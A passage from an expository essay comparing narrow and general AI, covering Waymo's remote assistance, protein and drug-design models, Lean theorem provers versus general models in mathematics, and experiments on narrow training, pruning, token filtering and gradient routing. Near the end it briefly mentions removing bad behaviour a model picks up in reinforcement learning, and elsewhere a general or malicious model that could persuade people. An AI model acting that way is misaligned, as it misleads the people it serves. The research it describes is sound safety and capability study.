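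Waymo produced these figures itself, for cities it chose, and they depend on its estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places. It publishes its data and methods, so others can check the estimate. The estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to erase the difference in injury crashes.

The cars also get help from remote agents. As of February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car encounters a confusing situation, it sends an agent a question, and the software can accept or reject the agent's advice. The agents don't watch the cars continuously or drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, a US-based response team that can move a stopped vehicle.

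Waymo didn't give the number of requests in that post, but its other figures set an upper limit on how much advice the cars received. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, and 70 agents working around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week. Even if every agent were always busy, the cars would get no more than one minute of advice for every 5.7 miles. The true amount is probably much lower, because agents have to be free when a request arrives.

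However, one person can help more than 40 cars only if they don't all need help at once, and an average doesn't show what happens when they do. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software was designed to treat junctions with dead lights as four-way stops, but cars sometimes sent a request to a human agent for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that they backed up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until the company suspended the service.

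Other companies are harder to judge. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven operators and found that their safety practices were inconsistent and that they disclosed very little about their remote staff. In a reply the office published, the driverless truck company Aurora wrote that its specialists can only advise, not steer.

A Waymo car can only drive, and it doesn't teach itself new skills, but the technology behind it is less clearly narrow than it used to be. In December 2025 Waymo described a driving model with two parts. A fast part combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. A slower part is a vision-language model adapted from Google's general-purpose Gemini so that it could draw on broad knowledge in rare situations, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. Waymo uses large models like this to train smaller ones that fit in a car. In February 2026 it also announced a simulator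 based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model that can generate many kinds of environment.

It isn't public how much of Gemini's general knowledge survives in the smaller models, or how much worse the cars would drive without it. Waymo was already running a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, well before it described these models, so it didn't need broadly trained models to start. They may be needed for situations the earlier software couldn't handle. If so, driving resembles translation in that a narrow system handled the ordinary cases first, and engineers then turned to general-purpose systems for the unusual ones.

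### Protein structure and drug design

Biologists considered predicting protein structure one of the great unsolved problems of their field, but it was never a standard example of an AI-complete task. It arguably isn't an AI problem by Yampolskiy's definition, because people can't reliably work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence.

In 2020, AlphaFold achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 at a biennial competition where teams predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. The organisers regarded anything above 90 as roughly comparable with an experiment. AlphaFold's designers had built a good deal of biology into it. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species gives clues about which parts are close together.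 The network learned to combine these clues by training on about 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over half a century.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Its makers reported that it was nearly as accurate as detailed physical simulations and about a thousand times faster. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, announced a drug design engine that it said was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on an especially difficult set of proteins and drugs. Independent scientists can test Boltz-2, which is freely available, but not Isomorphic's engine.

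All of these systems are broader than the AlphaFold of 2020, but none is useful outside molecular biology. They are the best evidence that narrow systems can keep improving, and even widen their scope, without becoming general.

AI systems that design drug molecules do only part of the work of drug discovery. Researchers still have to choose a disease, decide which protein to interfere with, and find out whether interfering with it helps patients. Insilico Medicine has gone further than most by using AI to choose the target as well as to generate the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less.

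The trial's results are promising, but it was too small and short to establish that the drug works. People designed the trial, recruited the patients, watched for side effects and decided what to do next. That last step takes judgement across several fields, which MIRI expects to require general intelligence. AlphaFold's success isn't evidence against that view, because AlphaFold doesn't make such decisions.

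### Bounded and open-ended versions

Each of these tasks has a version with limits and a version without them.

| Task | Bounded version | Open-ended version |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | win under fixed rules | learn and master any game that someone invents |
| Translation | turn a given text into another language, with an editor for important documents | decide how a poem or treaty should read in another culture, and answer for the result |
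| Driving | carry passengers in chosen cities, with people on call | drive wherever a person could, with nobody to ask |
| Proteins and drugs | predict the shape and binding of given molecules | find a treatment for a given disease |

Engineers have solved bounded versions of tasks once thought to need general intelligence, but nobody has solved the open-ended versions, at least not with a narrow system. For example, roon called *perfect* visual reasoning AGI-hard. The word "perfect" makes the task open-ended, so a robotaxi that crashes less often than people do doesn't disprove the claim. People who expect narrow AI to be enough tend to point to the bounded versions, while sceptics have the open-ended ones in mind, so both can be right.

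*Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988) described the limits of the expert systems of its time. These programs applied hundreds or thousands of hand-written rules, and they worked only in "microworlds" with clear limits, a complete theory and little change. Outside microworlds, they failed suddenly and could not recover. Chess is a perfect microworld, but a system that learned from data can handle city traffic, which is nothing like one. Narrow AI can therefore do much more than it could in 1988, and a task's messiness no longer shows that narrow AI can't do it.

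People keep the systems' tasks narrow. They choose the cities where the cars drive, advise the cars when they need help, correct the translations and pick the proteins. How much human work this takes depends on how often a case falls outside what the system can handle. If a car needs advice once in a thousand miles, a narrow system and a small staff can deliver nearly all the benefit of a general driver. Every drug research project requires at least one decision, and often several, that no tool can make, and the project can't continue without it. Aguirre's answer, that human experts can supply what the tools lack, is a good one wherever people are fast enough and the difficult cases don't arrive all at once.

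### A label that moves

Latent Space repeats a remark, usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Mallery described the same pattern in 1988, writing that an AI technique starts with an almost mystical aura and becomes an ordinary tool once people understand it. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who developed the distorted-text puzzles called CAPTCHAs, tried to define a hard AI problem formally, partly as one that no current program could solve and that AI researchers agreed was hard. By that definition, reading distorted text stopped being a hard AI problem once programs could do it.

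Judging a task hard because today's programs can't do it is sensible for security, since a website only needs a puzzle that those programs can't solve. But it can't show whether the task needs general intelligence. If researchers call a task AGI-complete while it is unsolved, and withdraw the label as soon as a narrow system succeeds, no result could count against the label. Hofstadter's prediction about chess was better because he named the task and the kind of program that would do it, so Deep Blue's success could prove him wrong.

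The record is also biased in the other direction. Chess and protein structure are famous because narrow systems solved them, and a list of solved problems can't include the ones that narrow systems will never solve. The count should also include programming, which Yampolskiy gave as his first example of an "AI-hard" problem, one at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, because a perfect programmer could write a program that passes the Turing test. In 2012 no software could program outside strictly restricted domains. In 2022 models could already turn a short comment into code, but Latent Space suggested that turning a written request for a change into working code might be AGI-hard. Coding agents now do this routinely, and the best of them run on general language models, which are also among the strongest systems in mathematics.

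The success of general models at programming doesn't prove that the task requires a general system, because companies had already built these models and had little reason to try anything narrower. But it is a reason not to assume that narrow systems will master every task as they did chess. A request for a software change can concern payroll, shipping or medical records, and the programmer has to understand what the customer meant. No narrow system has come close to doing that across the whole range of software. The claim that one could is as easy to test as Hofstadter's, by trying to train a system to program well while teaching it as little else as possible.

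## Specialised provers and general models in mathematics

In mathematics, several companies have built serious narrow rivals to general models, but nobody has done so in programming. Specialised provers and general language models have attempted the same competition problems, and a computer can check many of the results. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of narrow and general AI, although it does not control for budget or training data.

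### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Most AI developers use one called Lean, along with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that its users have written. Here is a complete Lean proof that if *P* and *Q* are both true, then *Q* and *P* are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro h
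  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and → for "implies". The second assumes *P* ∧ *Q* and names the assumption h, which leaves *Q* ∧ *P* to prove. The third supplies the right half of h, which proves *Q*, and then the left half, which proves *P*. If the author swaps the halves, Lean rejects the line because it contains a proof of *P* where the goal needs a proof of *Q*.

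Tactics are Lean commands, such as "intro" and "exact", that each build part of a proof term, a single object that spells out the whole argument. A small program called the kernel then checks the term against the rules of logic. Even a complicated or faulty tactic does no harm, because the kernel will reject a bad term whoever or whatever produced it. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step and add new axioms, so anyone who relies on a proof has to check for both.

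### Training AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof looks for Lean proofs in much the same way as AlphaZero looks for chess moves. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe its training:

1. They trained a fairly small network, with 3 billion parameters, on code and mathematical text. They then showed it about 300,000 steps from Mathlib proofs, so that it learned which tactic a person would use next.
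2. A version of Gemini, Google's general language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. A bad translation was still useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove whatever it said.
3. AlphaProof attempted these statements. At each step the network suggested tactics and estimated how much work remained, and a search program tried the most promising ones in Lean.
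4. Whenever Lean confirmed a proof or a disproof, the network trained on it and so made better suggestions afterwards.
5. For an especially hard problem, the system generated simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of it, and repeated steps 3 and 4 on those until it could solve the original.

The network loses a point for every tactic it uses, so it learns to prefer short proofs. If a proof splits into separate parts, only the longest part counts. A proof with two parts of five tactics each therefore loses five points, while one with parts of three and seven loses seven, though both contain ten tactics. This rewards the system for dividing a problem into pieces of similar difficulty.

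The main training run used 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days, or about 80,000 chip-days. AlphaProof then solved 33% of past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes on one chip per problem, and 44% with twelve hours. It solved 58% when the fifth step used an average of 500 chip-days per problem, a thousand times more computation than the twelve-hour runs. It solved about three quarters of the problems in number theory and algebra, but only a fifth of those in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

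AlphaProof is narrow because it works only in Lean. But it has the other two marks of generality to a small degree, since its learning procedure comes from a program that mastered board games, and it can train itself on an unfamiliar problem without an engineer's help.

### One point short of gold

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives the gold threshold as 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems.

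AlphaGeometry 2 is even more specialised. A symbolic engine works out what follows from a diagram, and a language model suggests additions to the diagram. In the 2024 problem, it added a point that formed a right angle and created several pairs of similar triangles. It solved the problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language.

AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its solutions. This narrow system did the proving but relied on people and a general model for other steps. Human experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the five problems it attempted asked for an answer, such as a list of all functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. Hubert and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a public general model, suggest hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

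### Gold in ordinary prose

At the 2025 Olympiad, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used a general language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Both models solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The official markers graded Google's answers, and OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

These models differed somewhat from ordinary chatbots. The blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that it gave Gemini extra training in multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, more time to think, a set of good solutions to earlier problems, and general tips on Olympiad questions. The post considers most of this rather general, and far less than a human contestant's preparation. That seems fair, but xAI's Grok 4, another general model of the time, scored only 11.9%, so being a general model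 wasn't enough to win a medal.

Specialised provers reached the same level that year. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits Harmonic's system Aristotle with a gold-medal performance in Lean. ByteDance's Seed-Prover had a silver-level score by the end of the contest and completed a fifth problem afterwards. On the December 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, a newer Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 problems. Two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

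By the end of 2025, specialised provers and general models were roughly equal at competition mathematics. The main difference was that people had to read the general models' proofs line by line, while Lean could check the provers' proofs in minutes.

### Problems nobody had solved

Competition problems have known answers, and so do the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, which the institute Epoch AI released in 2025. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. This makes scoring easy, but a model can reach the right answer by a faulty argument. The test also doesn't suit systems like AlphaProof, which produce proofs rather than answers.

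General models have since become too good for many such tests. OpenAI began to pose open problems on a large scale after its model saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Open problems have no answer key, so somebody has to judge the proofs. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to try their AI models on ten research questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

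Lean offered a way to reduce that work. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, then the company's next major model. The model produced the arguments, and people helped write them up and formalise them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computation for finding all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000. AlphaProof does all its proving inside Lean, whereas Astra found an argument first and then used Lean to check it.

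In September, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was that they don't. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

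The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error, but OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

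About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, which anyone can check by computer. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the papers to be correct or repairable. But he expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help outsiders judge how capable the model is, because successes alone don't show how often it fails or on what kinds of problem.

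Since October, outsiders have confirmed parts of individual results. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. It convened five outside physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied after checking that the formal version matched the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code was about a million lines long. The physicists wrote that they did not claim to fully understand the separate 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet published.

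On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns expressions that look similar but may differ greatly in how hard they are to compute. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate determinants of large tables quickly, but nobody knows a fast general method for permanents, and the conjecture implies that there isn't one. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), though there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. Using several checkers guards against a bug in one of them, but not against a mistake in the statement they all check.

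### What a checked proof leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what its author intended. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers start at zero. If a translator writes "natural numbers" and forgets to exclude zero, the formal statement is false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean would accept a valid one-line disproof of that statement, which would not disprove Fermat's theorem.

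Lean's community therefore treats statements and proofs differently. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, software checks the solutions, but each new problem first goes through a careful review. Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, a library of open problems in Lean, asks users to report and correct faulty translations. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. The five physicists could vouch for the Yang–Mills statement without following the argument, because a statement and its definitions are far shorter than a million lines of code.

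A Lean proof also doesn't certify the written paper that accompanies it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for a Lean version of this argument, ChatGPT returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the Lean check succeeded although the original argument was wrong.

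Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper bounds a function by using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves a weaker claim by a different route. They say the Lean code doesn't show that the paper is right, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution and that the problem is unlikely to be fatal, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

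The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn the method and use it elsewhere, because they will read the paper instead of the code. Some of the 722 manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible.

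Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities can be harder than determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is impossible in general. Their argument concerns all possible texts, so people can still check a single translation, as the physicists did.

A checked proof doesn't show that the system that found it is trustworthy. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from AlphaProof, a general model or a malicious one, and proving something about an AI system itself is a separate and much harder task. This weakens one argument for narrow provers, because people don't need a narrow system to trust a theorem. A better argument is that narrow provers can do less besides mathematics. AlphaProof outputs only the next step of a proof, whereas a general model that proves theorems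 can also write software or try to persuade people, and Lean can't check whether those activities are safe.

### Breadth, scale and money

General models have gone further than specialised provers on open problems, but not necessarily because they are general. They probably also had far more computation and investment behind them. AlphaProof's 3 billion parameters are few by the standards of leading general models, though developers rarely publish those models' sizes. The cost of the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. Information Age reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computation. OpenAI denies the allegations.

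Specialised provers aren't purely narrow. AlphaProof needed Gemini to translate its training problems, and Aristotle combines its search for formal proofs with reasoning in ordinary language. Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved every problem on the Putnam exam, is Anthropic's general coding agent with tools for Lean. It matched the best specialised prover on that exam, so a company that already has a strong general model may gain little by training a separate prover.

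Companies have moved from specialised provers towards general models. In 2022 OpenAI trained a specialised Lean prover through eight rounds of searching for proofs and retraining on the ones it found. In 2025 the company won its Olympiad gold with a general model. Start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math still specialise in mathematics, but not necessarily as an alternative to AGI. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that businesses are interested partly because they see mathematical precision, combined with machine learning, as the key to general intelligence.

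The comparison supports narrow AI at competition level. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together came within a point of gold in 2024, with people stating the problems and a general model suggesting answers. Research may be different because, as Hubert and colleagues point out, competition problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematicians also build theories and invent new concepts. The specialised provers Aristotle and AxiomProver have made a start on research, each formalising solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but solving stated problems does not show that they can build theories.

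Thane Ruthenis argued in 2023 that only a general intelligence could invent new abstractions. Root.cz reports that many of the recent results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. If mathematicians confirm this, general models have done something close to inventing abstractions in Ruthenis's sense. That would not show that a narrow prover couldn't do the same, because nobody has given one comparable resources.

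A fairer test would compare two models of equal size, trained with equal computation and given the same search program and open problems in Lean. One would be trained only on mathematics and code, and the other on data from many subjects. If the specialised model did as well as the general one, the recent success of general models would owe more to scale and money than to breadth of training. If it did worse, researchers would still have to find out which outside knowledge had helped, and whether they could supply it without making the prover general.

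## Whether narrow skills can be learned from narrow training

Training two large provers, one on mathematics alone and one on everything, would be expensive. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied a similar question with networks small enough to train dozens of times. They asked when a network can learn a narrow skill from examples of that skill alone, and whether people can extract one skill from a network that has learned many. The obstacles they report carry more weight because Tegmark is a leading advocate of tool AI.

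### A skill that depends on simpler ones

The task is to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits (0s and 1s) contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network receives 64 random bits and four switches. Each switch stands for a group of four bits, and the groups don't overlap. If one switch is on, the network has to output the parity of that group. If all four are on, it has to output the parity of all 16 bits together. The training examples include the right answers but don't show which bits are in which group.

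Suppose the four groups contain 1011, 0110, 1000 and 1110. With only the first switch on, the answer is "odd", because 1011 contains three 1s. With all four switches on, the answer is "odd" because there are nine 1s in total. A network that already had the parity of each group could find this second answer more easily, because three of the four groups are odd and three is an odd number.

There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, but about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose 16. Accuracy also doesn't show when a network is close to learning parity, because a network that had found 15 of the 16 bits and ignored the last would be right half the time, the same as tossing a coin.

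Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on equal shares of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and another 40 on the combined task alone. Within 2 × 10⁹ examples, 27 of the first 40 learned the combined task, most of them within 2 × 10⁸, but none of the second 40 did. The combined task made up only a fifth of the first group's training, so the successful networks had seen fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

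These networks had two hidden layers (layers between input and output). The likely explanation is that the first layer computes the parity of each group and the second combines the four results. Networks with one hidden layer learned more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to make the network as large as the two-layer ones did not help. But even the one-layer networks learned faster than those trained on the combined task alone, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

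The experiment shows that narrow training can fail where broader training works. But the broader training adds only the four simple tasks that make up the combined one, and a network that learns all five can still only compute parity. A designer who knew which simpler skills make up a complex one could teach them and keep the system narrow. This is difficult when nobody knows what those skills are. Medical research might require chemistry and statistics, but it might also require much of what MIRI would like to leave out, such as human psychology.

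Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know whether the effects are as strong in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text, which was true at least of Waymo's early driverless service.

Some skills can clearly be learned from narrow training. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes Mini-Enedina, a language model with only 37.5 million parameters. It was trained on one engineering problem, analysing loaded beams with Timoshenko theory, and is deliberately useless at anything else. Its outputs always had the required structure. Its perplexity, which measures its uncertainty about each next piece of text, was 1.08, where 1 means complete certainty.

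Those results are less impressive than they sound. An analysis with the right structure can still contain a wrong number, and highly regular text is easy to predict. The training data also came from validated physical simulations, so the model was learning to reproduce answers that existing software could already calculate. Leitão Filho and his co-authors argue, much as Goldfeder and colleagues do, that a specialist will beat a generalist of the same size. But they assume that domains are independent enough, which isn't true in the parity task.

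### Cutting a general model down

If narrow training fails, developers can train a broad network and then try to keep only the skill they want. One method is pruning, which removes parts of a trained network. Another is distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one.

Pruning would be simple if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and his co-authors tested this by training networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks, then pruning them to keep one family. In some networks, this permanently removed the ability to do the other family. In others, the two skills were entangled, and even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the skill they wanted to keep, a little retraining often restored part of the other.

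A penalty on the network's weights gave cleaner results. During extra training on the wanted family, the researchers added a cost of

*R* = Σ √(Σ *w*²),

where the inner sum runs over the weights *w* attached to one neuron and the outer sum over all neurons. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 therefore adds 5 to the total. Because of the square root, the pressure on a neuron doesn't ease off as its weights shrink, so a neuron that contributes nothing tends to disappear completely. After this training the researchers could remove more neurons, and they could not recover the unwanted family at any level of pruning.

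They then tried to strip a real language model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, down to its skill at predicting Python code. They estimated how much each part of the network mattered for Python, removed the parts that mattered least, and trained what was left on more Python to repair the damage. For comparison, they also removed parts at random. Removing parts by importance worked better at first, but the advantage disappeared after a moderate amount of repair training. In one comparison, when the model pruned by importance had just recovered the original model's average error of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's error was 1.301.

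So this method found no distinct set of Python neurons to keep. Still, for the same amount of data and the same network size, pruning and repairing Llama gave better Python predictions than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger Llama. It also beat both alternatives on the simpler task of recognising handwritten even digits with small networks.

That is useful to a company that already has a general model and wants a cheaper one for a single job. It is less useful to someone who hopes to avoid general models, because a general model must still be trained first, and the comparison excludes that cost.

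The researchers also did not test the pruned language models on anything but Python, so the experiment does not show whether the models became narrow as well as smaller. Knowledge of other subjects may well have remained, since random removal worked as well as careful removal. Michaud and his co-authors add that they used a simple method to choose what to prune, and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better.

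### Whether learning one subject improves others

If skills share components, practicing one should improve others. Several groups have tested this by taking language models pretrained on a large amount of varied text and using reinforcement learning to train them further on problems from a single domain.

Training in one domain can have surprising effects in others. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra results by 21.8%, although the models remained poor at the games themselves. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 with one version of the training data, and to 21.13 with another. The same training reduced coding performance, an example of the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues describe.

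The benefits are also uneven. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models got better at mathematics, coding and science when they practised other subjects, but that logic, simulation and work with tables mostly required practice of their own. Even in mathematics and coding, scores rose much less on harder tests than on easier ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with 4 billion parameters, which improved at mathematics with training in other domains while its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed. That is hard to reconcile with the large gain in puzzles from mathematical training, so the effect probably depends on the model and the choice of puzzles.

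The training method matters as well as the subject, so two developers could train models on the same narrow subject and end up with quite different breadth. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried much more of their improvement over to other subjects than those trained to imitate worked examples, which often got worse at other subjects.

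All of these models had already been trained on a broad range of text, so further training on mathematics may have drawn out abilities they already had. One explanation for the uneven results is that mathematics, code and science are common in that earlier text, while logic puzzles are rare. The experiments therefore show that skills overlap inside general models, but not that a model trained only on logic would be bad at it. If anything, the subjects that gained little from training on other subjects are more promising for a specialist model, because it would lose less by being trained on nothing else.

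### Leaving one subject out

Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars suggests that a model that learns one skill will also learn closely related skills, even unwanted ones. Researchers can test this by removing a subject from the training data and checking whether the model still learns it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove language models' knowledge of medicine while keeping their knowledge of biology. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters that did not learn from those tokens. The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An ordinary model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text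 as well as these models did. When the researchers removed whole documents instead of single tokens, an ordinary model needed about one-thirtieth.

This evidence suggests that medicine is much easier to separate from biology than driving red cars is from driving blue ones. The gap between filtered and ordinary models also grew with model size. It should have shrunk if the models had begun to work out the missing subject for themselves, as MIRI fears a large enough system would.

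But these models are tiny compared with the leading ones, and medical exams depend heavily on remembered facts. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may still be able to learn it. Even after filtering, a user can paste a chapter of a medical textbook into the conversation, and a more capable model could do much more with it than these could.

### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering also needs accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.

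In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed an alternative called gradient routing. Training normally adjusts weights throughout a network after every example. Gradient routing lets certain examples adjust only certain weights, so that knowledge of a subject collects in one place. In the newer version of the method, Shilov and his co-authors removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia:

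1. They reserved a small part of each block of the network for biology, consisting of 1 of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When the model read an article labelled as biology, only the reserved parts could change.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
4. On all the remaining articles, the whole network trained as usual.
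5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method works even when some labels are missing because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved parts start to specialise in biology, they also respond most strongly to unlabelled biology text, so most of what the model learns from that text ends up there too. The researchers measured this in a separate model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million Spanish tokens.

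Removing biology in this way made training about 5% less efficient. The model then needed 350 steps of retraining on biology to catch up with an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained with strict filtering. A model treated with a standard method that tries to erase knowledge after training needed only 50.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a shared core. Anyone running the finished model can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 possible combinations. Filtering the training data would take five training runs to produce just five of these versions, while this method produces all 16 in one run.

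With complete labels, the modular models closely matched models trained on filtered data. The researchers scored each model on a subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. When they labelled only half of the data, the modular model scored 60% on the removed subjects and the filtered model scored 85%. The 60% partly reflects general language skill, since much of predicting a virology paper is predicting ordinary grammar and scientific prose, which the core learns from other texts.

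In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* reported using the method on still larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised training. The goal there was to remove bad behaviour that a model picks up late in training, rather than to confine a whole subject.

Roland and his co-authors warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a wanted skill from an unwanted one when the two overlap heavily. They measured how well their models predict text, not what the models can do, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. A more basic limit for narrow AI is that these experiments remove only one or a few subjects, such as virology, so the model is still general. A narrow system would have to keep only one or a few subjects and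 leave out everything else.

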